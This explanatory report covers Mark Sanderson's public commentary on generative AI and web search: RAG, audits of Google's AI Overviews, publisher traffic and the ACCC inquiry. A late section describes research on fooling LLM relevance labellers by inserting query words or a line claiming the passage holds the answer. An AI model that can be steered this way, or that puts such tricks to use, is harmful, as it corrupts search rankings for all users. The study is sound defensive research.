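# Mark Sanderson on generative AI and the future of web search

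## Who Mark Sanderson is, and how search engines and AI answers work

Mark Sanderson is a computer scientist who has studied search engines for more than 30 years. He is Professor of Information Retrieval at RMIT University in Melbourne and Dean of Research and Innovation for its STEM College. He is also a chief investigator at the Australian Research Council Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), a national centre that spans nine universities. Information retrieval is the study of how to find documents that answer a person's need, and how to measure success. Web search is its most familiar application.

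Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many people now ask a chatbot what they would once have typed into Google, and Google places AI-written answers above its own links. Sanderson has commented publicly on this change in only four texts, two of which he wrote with colleagues. He has spent most of his career studying how to tell whether a search engine has returned the right results.

### Measuring search

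Sanderson received his doctorate from the University of Glasgow in 1997 and later joined the University of Sheffield. RMIT University credits him on its staff page, *Mark Sanderson*, as the first researcher to show the value of snippets, the short extracts under each link on a results page. In 2003 he co-founded imageCLEF, an annual exercise in which research groups test image search systems on shared tasks. The SIGIR Academy, which honours leading researchers in information retrieval, admitted him in 2024. The academy admits three to five new members a year, according to Campbell (2024) in *Prof Mark Sanderson inducted into the 2024 SIGIR Academy*.

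Search queries often leave out what the user wants. Someone who types "BBC" probably wants the broadcaster's home page and expects the engine to work that out. No theory predicts how well a given engine will do this, so researchers have to test it. *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems* (Sanderson, 2010) surveys nearly 60 years of work on the field's standard tool for such tests, the test collection. A test collection consists of a fixed set of documents, a set of queries, and a record of which documents are relevant to which query. The researcher runs every query through the system, compares the results with the record, and computes a score. Two simple scores are precision, the share of returned documents that are relevant, and recall, the share of all relevant documents that the system returned. If a collection holds twelve documents relevant to a query and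 a system returns ten documents, six of them relevant, its precision is 0.6 and its recall is 0.5.

Such scores are only as reliable as the human judgements behind them, and people disagree. Sanderson describes an early test, published by a researcher named Gull in 1956, in which two groups searched for documents on the same 98 requests and each decided for itself what was relevant. Their decisions were quite different because one group interpreted the requests more liberally.

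The same difficulty has returned with large language models (LLMs), programs that are trained on very large amounts of text and write by predicting what comes next. Search companies and researchers now use them in place of people to produce relevance labels, which rate how well a document answers a query and are used to train and test search engines. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025), Marwah Alaofi, Paul Thomas, Falk Scholer and Sanderson gave nine models some 4,200 short passages that human judges had already assessed. The judges had marked 33% of the passages relevant. Given basic instructions, OpenAI's GPT-4 marked 53% relevant and Cohere's Command-R+ marked 84%. GPT-4's "not relevant" labels matched the human labels 92% of the time, but its "relevant" labels matched only 56% of the time.

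The wrongly approved passages tended to contain the words of the query without answering it. The researchers therefore inserted query words into random and irrelevant passages, which strongly influenced the models' judgments. All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, and the most accurate, GPT-4o, had a rate of 32%, close to the human rate. The finding still matters because a search engine trained on such labels may learn to favour pages that merely repeat the query.

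### The four public texts

- On 4 September 2023, Google's 25th birthday, The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers, published an article by Sanderson, Julian Thomas, Kieran Hegarty and Lisa Given, all of RMIT. Sanderson, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *Google turns 25*, warn that people may come to trust AI summaries blindly.
- On 19 March 2024 RMIT issued a comment by Sanderson alone, five short paragraphs long, in RMIT University's *Experts available*. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the country's competition regulator, had called for submissions on search engines the day before. He was surprised that chatbots had taken so little of the market.
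- On 17 April 2024 five researchers answered the ACCC's call: Sanderson, Daniel Angus, Aaron Snoswell, Dana McKay and Johanne Trippas. Sanderson, Angus and colleagues (2024), in *Submission to the Digital platform services inquiry*, take up six of the regulator's questions, among them how far chatbots compete with search.
- On 26 May 2026 RMIT issued a second comment by Sanderson alone, four paragraphs on the growing use of chatbots for general searching, as RMIT University's *Is the Google search dead?* (2026). He answers that search survives in partnership with AI.

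Neither joint text shows who wrote which part, so the views in each belong to all its authors. Sanderson's two solo comments are brief quotations for journalists and cite no studies. He appears to have made no public statement on Microsoft's launch of Bing Chat in February 2023, the first large attempt to combine a chatbot with a search engine. The comment RMIT University released at the time came from another researcher, Samar Fatima.

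### How a web search engine works

A search engine does most of its work before anyone types a query. It starts by sending out crawlers, which Longpre, in *AI crawler wars threaten to make the web more closed for everyone*, describes as bots that visit millions of websites every day and report what they find. The engine uses the copies they bring back to build an index, which lists the pages that contain each word, much like the index at the back of a book. For the query "bereavement fare", the engine then only needs to look up two entries instead of reading the web again.

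The engine next matches the query to pages. In keyword search, it compares the words of the query with the words on each page. Google also compared them with anchor text, the words that other sites use when they link to a page. In the 2023 article, Sanderson and colleagues rate anchor text above PageRank, Google's better-known method of scoring pages by counting links.

A common query matches far more pages than anyone could read, so the search engine has to rank them, usually in stages. First, a fast formula, often BM25, scores each page by the query words it contains. Rare words add more to the score, and each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. Slower, more accurate programs then reorder the top candidates, perhaps a thousand pages, with the goal of putting the page most likely to be relevant first.

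The search engine then shows the user links, each with a snippet from the page. In the book chapter *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2024), Marwah Alaofi, Negar Arabzadeh, Charles Clarke and Sanderson point out that the engine may fail to find the right information, or may find a page that is wrong, but it does not alter what the page's author wrote. Readers can open the source and judge it, and when they do, the site gains a visitor. In *AI is eating website traffic, websites are blocking AI* (2026), McKay and Spina call the exchange of free access for links a social contract that held for 30 years.

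### How a chatbot answers without searching

A chatbot that does not search answers from statistical patterns learned in training, rather than from an index or stored pages. During training, a language model processes an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers to predict each next word from the words before it. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. To answer, the model produces one likely word or part of a word, adds it to the text so far, and repeats. ChatGPT worked this way at its launch, so it could not look up anything that had happened after its training and had no page to cite as its source.

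This also explains hallucination, a false or invented statement that a language model presents as fact. If someone asks about an obscure airline's refund deadline, the model can complete the sentence with a period such as 30 or 90 days, whether or not this airline has a deadline, because such periods are common in the many airlines' rules in its training text. A search engine that finds nothing returns an empty page, but Memon and West (2024) observe in *Search engines post-ChatGPT* that a language model tends to produce a guess.

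Researchers disagree about what counts as a "hallucination". Memon and West argue that a model is, in a sense, always hallucinating, because the same process produces both true and false sentences. They prefer not to use the word for an answer that garbles a real source, an error they attribute to missing context. Other researchers do use it for such answers, and the definition above covers both cases.

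### One question through a search-and-answer system

The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system first searches for documents and then has a language model write an answer from them. Sanderson and colleagues explain in their submission to the ACCC that RAG is meant to limit hallucination by relying on the search engine, which is relatively good at finding relevant and authoritative pages. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its ordinary results, also use RAG, according to the RMIT researcher Oleg Zendel in *Should you trust Google’s AI Overview?* (RMIT University, 2025).

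Take a traveller who has to fly to a funeral and wonders about the reduced fare that some airlines offer to the bereaved.

1. The traveller asks, in ordinary words, "Can I claim the bereavement fare after I have bought my ticket?"
2. The system turns the question into one or more search queries, for instance "bereavement fare claim after purchase".
3. A search engine runs the query and returns a ranked list. Suppose that the airline's own policy page, a travel blog and a forum thread come out on top. The system places text from these pages in front of the language model, together with the question.
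4. The model writes an answer. It still predicts one word after another, but the retrieved text is now part of what it predicts from, so the answer tends to follow that text.
5. The system attaches links to the pages that are meant to support each statement.

Some systems draft an answer first and then search for sources that support it. Others alternate between searching and writing several times before the user sees anything.

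An error can enter at the third step if the search engine retrieves a poor page. The blog may describe another airline, or a rule that lapsed years ago. In a list of links, the traveller would see the blog's name next to the airline's and could choose between them, but in a single written paragraph that difference is easy to miss. The policy page may also be missing from the results, leaving the model with only the blog, the forum and its training. For this reason, Alaofi and colleagues suggest in their chapter that recall may be the better test of the search component. A program can work through far more results than a person would, but the right page has to be among them.

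At the fourth step the model can misread a good page. Memon and West found an example in November 2023, when they typed "problems with abort" into an experimental version of Google's AI search. The answer attributed a fourfold risk of infection to abortion and cited The Texas Tribune. The newspaper had reported the reverse, that among women whose waters had broken early, the risk was higher for those who did not end the pregnancy.

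The last weak point is the citation, which may not support the sentence it follows. Memon and West quote a study by Liu and colleagues of four early AI search engines, including Bing Chat. Only 51.5% of the sentences were fully supported by their citations, and about a quarter of the citations did not support their sentence. Those figures are for 2023 products and are little guide to the error rate today. When Memon and West asked two other services about "Jevin's theory of social echoes", which does not exist, both gave confident explanations with references.

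The traveller's question has come before a tribunal. Alaofi and colleagues describe in their chapter how the chatbot on Air Canada's website told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim the bereavement rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page on the airline's site, but under the policy on that page he had to apply beforehand. Air Canada refused to pay, arguing that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, and allowed his claim. The chatbot's inner workings are not public, but Alaofi and colleagues treat it as a RAG system because it gave both a written answer and a supporting link. They conclude that someone has to check the finished answer even when the sources are clean.

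### The products in order

- ChatGPT: OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022.
- Bing Chat and Bard: Microsoft announced its AI-powered Bing on 7 February 2023, the date given in LitNet's *To Google or to chat getting information is likely to change*. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in the same week, as Wright (2023), in *Welcome to the new search wars*, reported.
- AI Overviews: Google introduced them in the United States in May 2024 and in Australia in October 2024.
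- AI Mode: Google's chatbot-like search, which answers in conversation and shows fewer links, opened to Australians on 8 October 2025, according to ADM+S's *Google’s AI Mode* (2025).

When the 2023 article appeared, Google's AI summaries were still an experiment that users had to opt into. The 2024 comment and submission both came before the general release of AI Overviews, the submission by only a month. When the May 2026 comment was made, AI Mode had been available in Australia for more than seven months.

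## The 2023 article: trust in AI summaries and the loss of original sources

Sanderson and three colleagues published an article for Google's 25th birthday in September 2023. It is mostly a history of how people have looked for information since the 1950s, but in the last few paragraphs they predict that people will commonly read a short summary at the top of the results page instead of digging for information themselves. They worry that readers may come to trust these summaries blindly, and that errors may spread when others paraphrase a summary again and leave out its sources. They also worry that AI may change search without widening access, because more content is available only for a fee.

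The authors gave no figures for any of this, but researchers have since measured much of it. Sanderson and colleagues disclose that Google Australia has helped fund ADM+S, Sanderson's research centre, which his co-author Julian Thomas leads.

### From librarians to free search

In the 1950s, people in Western countries got much of their information from local libraries. Librarians answered telephone queries from businesses, replied to letters, helped parents with health questions, and gave tourists travel tips. The service was free, but an answer could take hours, days or weeks.

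By the 1990s libraries also subscribed to commercial search services, which were quicker but expensive. The article's main example is FT PROFILE, a Financial Times service that covered every British broadsheet newspaper over a five-year period. Users had to remember typed commands, and the results came back in date order, so they still had to scan the articles for relevant ones. Access cost £1.60 a minute (£4.65 in 2023 money), so half an hour of searching cost £48 (about £140).

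Google launched in 1998 and did away with both the commands and the charge for searching, but readers still have to pay to download some of the articles and books they find. Libraries that offer this material for free struggle with its rising cost. The article's argument about access depends on this difference between finding a document and being able to read it.

### Do readers trust the summaries blindly?

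Sanderson and colleagues feared that readers would grow complacent and wrote that checking AI answers against original sources would remain as important as ever. The harm from complacency depends on how often the answers are wrong and how often readers check them.

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public-service broadcasters, ran one of the largest tests of AI answers about news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common problem was sourcing, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31% of the answers. Major problems of accuracy, such as invented details or outdated information, appeared in 20%. Google's Gemini had serious sourcing problems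 in 72% of its answers, compared with fewer than 25% for each of the others.

The assistants had improved during the year. A BBC test published in February 2025 found significant problems in 51% of answers, compared with 37% in the later study, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals.

Google's AI Overviews do better on short factual questions. The AI company Oumi tested them for The New York Times on 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a standard set of such questions. The technology news site The Decoder reported that the overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved to a newer model. Google says the study has "serious holes".

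Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, checked whether the cited pages support an overview's claims. They collected 7,583 overviews on trending searches in March and April 2026, split them into 98,020 individual claims, and had a language model compare each claim with the text of the cited pages. The pages supported 89% of the claims. Another 7.0% appeared in none of the cited pages, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and for 1.4% the cited pages contradicted each other. The true share of unsupported claims may be lower than 11%, because the researchers did not read cited posts on social media and video sites. If those posts supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the share would fall to about 5.3%.

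Medical questions gave a much worse result. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 of them to Google in September 2026. They estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that carried a citation, with a margin from 45% to 69%. Physicians had also written marking criteria for each question, and for 2,065 of the answered questions these named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, such as that fortnightly blood tests are enough for a drug that can become toxic within days. The overview made such a claim in 22.2% of these cases. However, the overviews lost accuracy marks mostly for omissions rather than falsehoods, and they referred emergencies to care with proper urgency 94.9% of the time.

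Xu and colleagues had found support for 94.8% of the claims in health overviews, which is hard to reconcile with the 56.7% that Agnoli and colleagues found. Part of the gap probably comes from the questions. Agnoli and colleagues took theirs from a set of realistic conversations with chatbots, with a median length of 31 words. Xu and colleagues used trending searches, most of which were a few words long, and only 74 of the resulting overviews concerned health. They also accepted support from any page that the overview cited, whereas Agnoli and colleagues compared a statement with the pages attached to it. The answer to a quick search for a symptom is likely to be better supported than the answer to a long description of one's own case.

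In some tests, AI answers beat ordinary search results. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia and put them to six chatbots and four search engines. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than the search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports that every chatbot caught the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results fared worse than the chatbots.

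Kateryna Kasianenko, Ashwin Nagappa and Caroline Gardam, researchers at Sanderson's centre, found a similar weakness in Google's summaries, which they describe in *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (2026). In January 2026 they searched for two conspiracy theories, sometimes in the words a believer would use. Most overviews debunked the theories, if only briefly. But 12.5% of the overviews about "15-minute cities", a planning idea that some people believe is a plot to control residents, presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate.

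Few readers check the original sources. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. Their employer, the Pew Research Center, had published the findings on clicks in July 2025. When an AI Overview appeared, users clicked on a source cited in it in only about 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when no overview appeared. This difference remained after the researchers allowed for each person's habits and for the form of the query, which mattered because overviews appear more often for some kinds of query, especially questions.

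A later experiment tested whether AI Overviews cause people to click on fewer ordinary results. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 people in the United States to install a browser extension for two weeks. The extension left Google unchanged for one randomly chosen group, hid the AI Overviews from another, and sent a third to AI Mode. On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks on ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for those who had it hidden. The overview thus cut these clicks by 38%, which Agarwal and Sen have since revised to 39.8%. Links inside the overviews accounted for only about 8% of all clicks. Chatbot users may be a little more careful, as one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users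 of platforms*.

Not clicking on a source does not prove that a reader trusts the overview blindly. Someone who wants to know when a match starts has little reason to open the source, and even without an overview the people in the Pew data clicked on a result only 15% of the time. But nearly everyone who reads an overview will miss an error in it if the only way to notice the error is to open the cited page. The concern about complacency was well founded in that sense, even though the answers have become more accurate.

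Sanderson's colleagues at RMIT have given more specific advice. In a comment RMIT University issued in June 2025, Oleg Zendel says AI Overviews are great for quick, everyday questions, but tells people to consult an official website or a professional about visas or health. McKay and Spina suggest scrolling down and clicking on some of the actual results, which they consider more likely to be accurate. The NPR test is a reason to doubt that this is always true, but opening a result does let the reader see who wrote it.

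### Paraphrase without the source

Sanderson and colleagues also expected misinformation to get worse if nobody corrects faulty summaries, or if others paraphrase them again and present them without source material. To illustrate with an example that is not from the article, suppose a text is retold five times and each retelling has a 5% chance of adding an error. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that the text comes through without an added error is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so about 23% of such texts would contain at least one.

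A link to the source lets readers correct errors in a summary. Xu and colleagues give the example of an overview that described Artemis II, the crewed lunar flight of April 2026, as a mission that orbits the Moon. According to the cited material, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without going into orbit. Anyone who opened the source could correct the mistake within a minute. If people caught and corrected half of the new errors at each of the five retellings, the error rate per step would fall to 2.5% and about 88% of the texts would end up free of errors.

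If a blogger copies the sentence about Artemis II without the link, and an AI system later cites the blog, a reader who follows that citation will find the same mistake there. The answer will then seem confirmed, and to discover the mistake the reader would have to find the original page without a link from the blog.

AI systems already leave out sources, and the links they do provide don't always let readers verify the answer. Agnoli and colleagues found that 20.8% of statements in the medical overviews they studied were factual claims with no citation, and that 327 of the 3,481 overviews cited nothing at all. Overviews with no citations were more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%). ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026) reports that, in a study of more than 17,000 Australian search results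 from 2025, explanations of political issues often appeared without prominent links in the text. In Oumi's tests, the share of correct answers that a reader could not verify from the linked pages rose from 37% to 56% between October 2025 and February 2026, while accuracy improved.

McKay and Spina also point to a recent study in which about one in six of the sources used by AI search tools was an AI-generated website. An answer based on such a site is at least two steps removed from the original source.

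Other evidence is more reassuring. Among the pages Xu and colleagues examined, only 14.2% of those cited in overviews came from social media and similar platforms, compared with 49.9% of the links on the first page of ordinary results. The cited sites also scored higher for credibility than the first page as a whole, though slightly lower than its top three links, which people are most likely to read.

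Agnoli and colleagues found that the medical accuracy of an overview had no relation to how well its cited pages supported it, and that overviews without any citations scored about as well as the rest. They suggest that the model may rely mostly on what it learned in training, or may write the answer first and then look for matching links. In either case, the link does not show where the answer came from. Readers can still check the answer against the linked page, but Agnoli and colleagues note that people trust AI answers more when they include citations. A link that nobody opens may therefore add to the complacency that Sanderson and colleagues feared.

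These audits all examined single answers. They measured the error rate for one step and how often the source was missing, but not how fast errors build up from one retelling to the next.

### Free search and paid content

The article's history leads up to its argument about access. FT PROFILE let people who could pay search newspapers quickly, and Google made searching free but not the documents themselves. Sanderson and colleagues saw the AI industry's growth bringing a further shift towards fees and subscriptions.

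In one respect, AI has made information easier to get. AI Overviews are free and combine several pages into one answer. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes how The New York Times showed, in its lawsuit against OpenAI, that ChatGPT could even reproduce articles licensed only to paying customers. It is less clear how much readers value the convenience. When Agarwal and Sen hid the overviews, people reported finding information just as easily and being just as satisfied with the results.

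Publishers who supply the information lose visitors, and many depend on advertising. At least half of the pages cited in the overviews that Xu and colleagues collected carried display adverts, which earn money only when someone visits. Sadeddine and colleagues warn of cannibalization, in which readers stop visiting a site and its owner loses advertising revenue, subscriptions or donations. The owner may then stop publishing, which deprives the AI systems of material.

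Estimates of the loss vary a good deal. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared search visits to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German and French. Google had introduced AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024 but not yet in Germany or France. After that date, visits to the English articles fell by about 5% relative to the others, or roughly 100 million visits a month, probably because of the overviews. Other researchers still quote 15%, from an earlier version of the paper. The 5% figure is an average that includes many readers who saw no overview, since only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and Google showed overviews for only some searches.

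Some commercial publishers report far larger losses. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and the company cut 21% of its staff, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. AI Overviews cannot account for all of the decline, because it began two years before Google released them. Publishers cited as individual examples also tend to be the ones with the worst losses.

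Many sites have responded by blocking AI companies' crawlers. McKay and Spina reported in August 2026 that Cloudflare, which serves 30% or more of the 10,000 most popular sites, would block these crawlers by default on pages with advertising from 15 September. They expected this to remove up to 30% of the top sites from AI Overviews. That is an upper limit, because site owners can change the default. McKay and Spina also warn that sites containing misinformation are far less likely to block crawlers, so the material available for AI answers gets worse as good sites withdraw. In RMIT's *Growing tensions between AI and the World Wide Web*, McKay advises particular caution about AI summaries while the dispute lasts, and Spina asks how society should cover the cost of producing and maintaining information.

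Blocking AI companies leaves a page free for human readers, so it differs from the paid access that Sanderson and colleagues had in mind. Lost traffic gives publishers a reason to charge, but it does not measure how much content has moved behind payment since 2023. The clearest sign of a paid market is the licensing deal, in which an AI company pays a publisher for its content. Sadeddine and colleagues cite an estimate of $250 million over five years for OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, and point out that a blogger or small newspaper could hardly negotiate such a contract with every large AI company. They expect that if payment became general, readers would pay for the web through their use of AI. People without a subscription could then be in the same position as those who could not afford FT PROFILE.

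## The 2024 comment and submission: are chatbots competing with search engines?

In a comment that RMIT University issued on 19 March 2024, Sanderson said he was surprised by how little of the search market chatbots had taken in the nearly 16 months since ChatGPT's public release. He called the ACCC's inquiry into search engines timely and said it would be interesting to learn why products like ChatGPT had been unable to win market share, though he said they might still come to dominate. He also suspected that consumers and businesses would rate Google's results less highly than Google does. He said the results may well have improved, but the page carried more adverts, and these had become harder to tell from ordinary results.

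Others had expected faster change. In February 2023 Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, predicted that AI-powered search engines could overtake traditional ones in the next year or two. According to The New Daily's *Why AI could make people switch search engines*, he also saw an "existential threat" to Google, because people who get an answer straight away click less often, and Google earns its money from clicks on adverts. The same article featured Neeva, a search engine with AI-written answers, founded by former Google executives. Neeva closed its consumer search engine in June 2023, four months after it reached Australia, according to the inquiry's report, the ACCC's *Interim report 9* (2024).

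### What people typed into Google's chatbot

The ACCC had asked how far chatbots compete with search engines. In their submission of 17 April 2024, Sanderson and colleagues replied that one could only speculate at this stage, but offered one piece of evidence, a set of prompts that RMIT researchers had collected from crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) who had been using Google's chatbot Bard (now Gemini). Johanne Trippas, one of the submission's five authors, led that study. Trippas, Al Lawati and colleagues (2024) released 1,000 of the prompts, which date from early 2024, in *BIDD-1k*.

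Nearly 50% of the prompts were single-turn, meaning the user asked one thing and did not continue the conversation. And 36% of the users wrote prompts that averaged 15 words or fewer, which Sanderson and colleagues describe as a "web-search" style. They cautiously concluded that chatbots seem to compete with search engines.

The evidence is weaker than the conclusion. The length of a prompt does not show what someone wants. One of the released prompts, "show me your new animations", has only five words but is a request about the chatbot itself. A long prompt can also be a search, like the 31-word medical questions that Agnoli and colleagues put to Google. The single-turn figure is no clearer, since a person who asks for a birthday poem may also stop after one reply. Crowd workers are also not typical of the public. To show competition, the researchers would have to know whether people would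 have gone to Google if they had not had the chatbot.

The Washington Post sorted a random sample of 458 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million exchanges with ChatGPT-style chatbots. Willison (2024), in *4th August 2024*, reports that 17% were "search and other inquiries", behind creative writing and role-play (21%) and homework help (18%). Homework help probably includes some questions that a student would once have looked up. On these figures, chatbots were competing with search engines in 2024, but only for a minority of their uses.

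This fits with Sanderson's surprise in March, because two products can compete for the same questions while one still gets nearly all of them. Market share is also a poor measure of this kind of competition. The ACCC used figures from Statcounter, a web analytics company, in which Google, Bing, Yahoo, DuckDuckGo and Ecosia together make up almost 100% of the Australian market. These figures compare search engines only with one another, so they leave out the questions that people take to a chatbot instead. Suppose Australians put 1,000 questions to search engines, 940 of them to Google. If each engine loses 10% of its questions to ChatGPT, Google is left with 846 out of 900, which is still 94%.

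### Market share and chatbot use since

When the ACCC published its findings in December 2024, Google had 94% of the market, the same as in 2021. Bing had risen only from 3.9% to 4.7%, even though Microsoft was the first large company to add a chatbot to its search engine. The ACCC judged that AI's impact on search had so far been limited.

Its report partly explains what had puzzled Sanderson. Google was the default search engine on more than 91% of mobile browsers and 77% of desktop browsers in Australia, and most people keep the default. Microsoft told the regulator that it did not expect its chatbot, Copilot, to change Bing's share much, partly because default settings remain the most important way to reach users, even for chat-based search. OpenAI had money and a well-known product, but no web index of its own at the time.

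The ACCC also thought that ChatGPT's early growth had slowed, since it gained its first 100 million users within two months of launch but had only reached 200 million weekly users by August 2024. But *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by mid-2025. Google's Gemini app has since reached 1 billion users.

Google's search business has grown at the same time. In late October 2026 its parent company, Alphabet, reported that third-quarter revenue from "Google Search and other" had risen 12% from a year earlier to $63.35 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). These results contradict The Quicky, a news podcast from the Australian media company Mamamia, which advertised an episode in November on why that business "has stalled". Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai,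 said that queries were growing faster than at any time in five years, and credited the company's AI investments. If each follow-up question in AI Mode counts as a query, part of that growth may come from longer conversations rather than from more people or more subjects.

Alphabet's net income fell by 24%, but largely because its shareholdings lost $8.66 billion in value after a gain of $10.73 billion a year earlier. The advertising figures are better evidence of a slowdown. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that clicks on Google's adverts rose 8% in the quarter, compared with 11% over the first nine months of the year, and that each click cost advertisers 4% more. Together, these increases raise revenue by about 12%, so the business is still growing, but more slowly and now partly through higher prices.

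Chatbots have therefore become very large without shrinking Google's search business. Walsh's forecast is harder to judge, because he spoke of AI-powered search engines, and Google became one when it put AI Overviews on its results page in May 2024. He was roughly right about the technology if that counts, but so far he has been wrong about the threat to Google's revenue.

### The relevance labels behind Bing

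Generative AI also affects ordinary search results, according to the submission. Sanderson and colleagues describe a talk at RMIT in May 2023 in which Microsoft revealed that GPT-4 was creating most of the relevance labels used to train Bing. Until then, they write, people had assumed that only humans could do this work. Other search companies soon wanted to copy Microsoft, including some in Australia that had told the researchers so privately.

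Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023) explain the method in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*. The model receives a set of instructions, a query and the text of one web page. In the version they published, for a test on a public collection of documents, the model scores the page 0 (not relevant), 1 (relevant) or 2 (highly relevant). If instructed, it first scores how well the page matches the likely purpose of the search and how trustworthy the page is. The output is a number or a short row of numbers. For the query "bereavement fare claim after purchase", an airline's page on refunds for bereaved passengers might get a 2 and an advert for cheap flights a 0.

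Bing's engineers use large numbers of these labels to train the program that ranks pages. The program learns which features of a page tend to go with a high label and applies this to queries and pages that nobody has labelled.

Microsoft had good reasons to switch to GPT-4. It was 28% more accurate than Microsoft's typical crowd workers at predicting what real searchers preferred, produced labels ten times as fast, and cost a twentieth as much. Microsoft's own employees were 24% more accurate than the crowd workers but cost eight times as much, or 160 times as much as GPT-4. When Bing retrained parts of its ranking program on GPT-4's labels, its results improved in one step by about as much as they normally would in six months.

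The quality of the labels depends on the wording of the instructions. Thomas and colleagues measured agreement between the model and human judges with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases in which the two agree, and pₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80% of documents and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.6. The researchers reworded one set of instructions in 42 ways, and κ ranged from 0.50 to 0.72, with no obvious reason why one version did better than another. For comparison, two groups of trained human judges in an older study had a κ of 0.52.

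Wrong labels can do more damage than a wrong answer from a chatbot, because they affect the order of results for everyone, including people who never use AI. Suppose the model gives a 2 to pages that repeat "bereavement fare" without explaining how to claim it. The ranking program will learn to rank such pages higher, for other queries too. If the engineers then test the new ranking with labels from the same model, the results will appear to have improved.

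Sanderson examined this risk in his later study with Alaofi, Paul Thomas (the lead author of the Bing paper) and others. To measure how much matching words alone misled the models, they inserted the query into 100-word passages of random, ungrammatical text. With basic instructions, GPT-4 rated about 26% of these passages "perfectly relevant", a grade meant for text that contains the exact answer. It made fewer such errors with more detailed instructions. The random text rarely misled GPT-4o, a newer model, but the models generally did worse when the researchers inserted the query into real passages on other topics.

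They also tried a cruder trick, starting a passage with a sentence that said the passage contained the exact answer. Most of the larger models ignored this sentence when the rest of the passage was nonsense. Repeating likely search terms, an old method of pushing a page up the rankings, worked better than giving the model instructions.

GPT-4 did better in the Bing paper, whose figures imply that it labelled about 10% of the irrelevant documents as relevant. The figures of Alaofi and colleagues imply about 35% with the basic instructions. Their test was harder because they used passages that search systems had ranked in their top ten, so even the irrelevant ones looked plausible, and they counted a passage as irrelevant if it was merely related to the query. Their test is also closer to the choice a ranking program faces near the top of a results page.

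Bing also has protections that the experiment left out. Trained assessors relabel a sample every week, separate systems deal with spam, and Microsoft checks its labels against real searchers' stated preferences within some 2.5 million pairs of results. Thomas and colleagues still warn that website owners may start writing for the labelling model. The study with Alaofi shows how that could work, but not that it has happened to Bing.

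### Fast answers

Labelling can use a slow model because it happens before anyone searches, but an AI answer has to appear while the user waits. Sanderson and colleagues note that RAG is meant to limit hallucination. It also makes a chatbot dependent on a search engine, which complicates the idea that chatbots are replacing search engines.

Generative AI is also slow, because language models need a lot of computing for each answer. According to the submission, Google and Bing aim to respond in under a quarter of a second, and people search less often when an engine misses that target. Sanderson and colleagues said that meeting the target with generative AI in the search process was exceptionally hard, and that nobody had yet solved the problem.

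A month later Google released AI Overviews to the American public. Cost had been one obstacle, but it was already falling. The ACCC cites an estimate by Alphabet's chairman in early 2023 that an exchange with a language model cost about ten times as much as a keyword search. It also cites a report that Google cut the cost of its AI answers by more than 80% within a year.

The delay seems to have mattered less than the submission implied. Hundreds of millions of people use AI answers, whether or not the answers now arrive within a quarter of a second, and Google reports that searches have increased. A search engine can show its links at once and add the summary when it is ready. People who open ChatGPT have chosen to wait for a written answer, perhaps because it saves them from reading several pages. The research behind the quarter-second target dates from 2013, when users gained nothing by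 waiting for a slow results page.

### Adverts inside answers

In March Sanderson had complained about adverts that look like ordinary results. The ACCC came to a similar view, finding that search companies that depend on advertising appear to have had an incentive to make adverts more prominent and harder to tell apart from other results.

Sanderson and colleagues expected AI answers to make this worse. An advert in a list of links has its own entry, but a company can place a product inside a chatbot's reply, as Bing was already doing, and the reader may not notice which part is the advert. The submission also cites research on Amazon's Alexa, which found that people can remember brands better when smart speaker adverts are more interactive. Chatbot adverts could therefore also be more effective.

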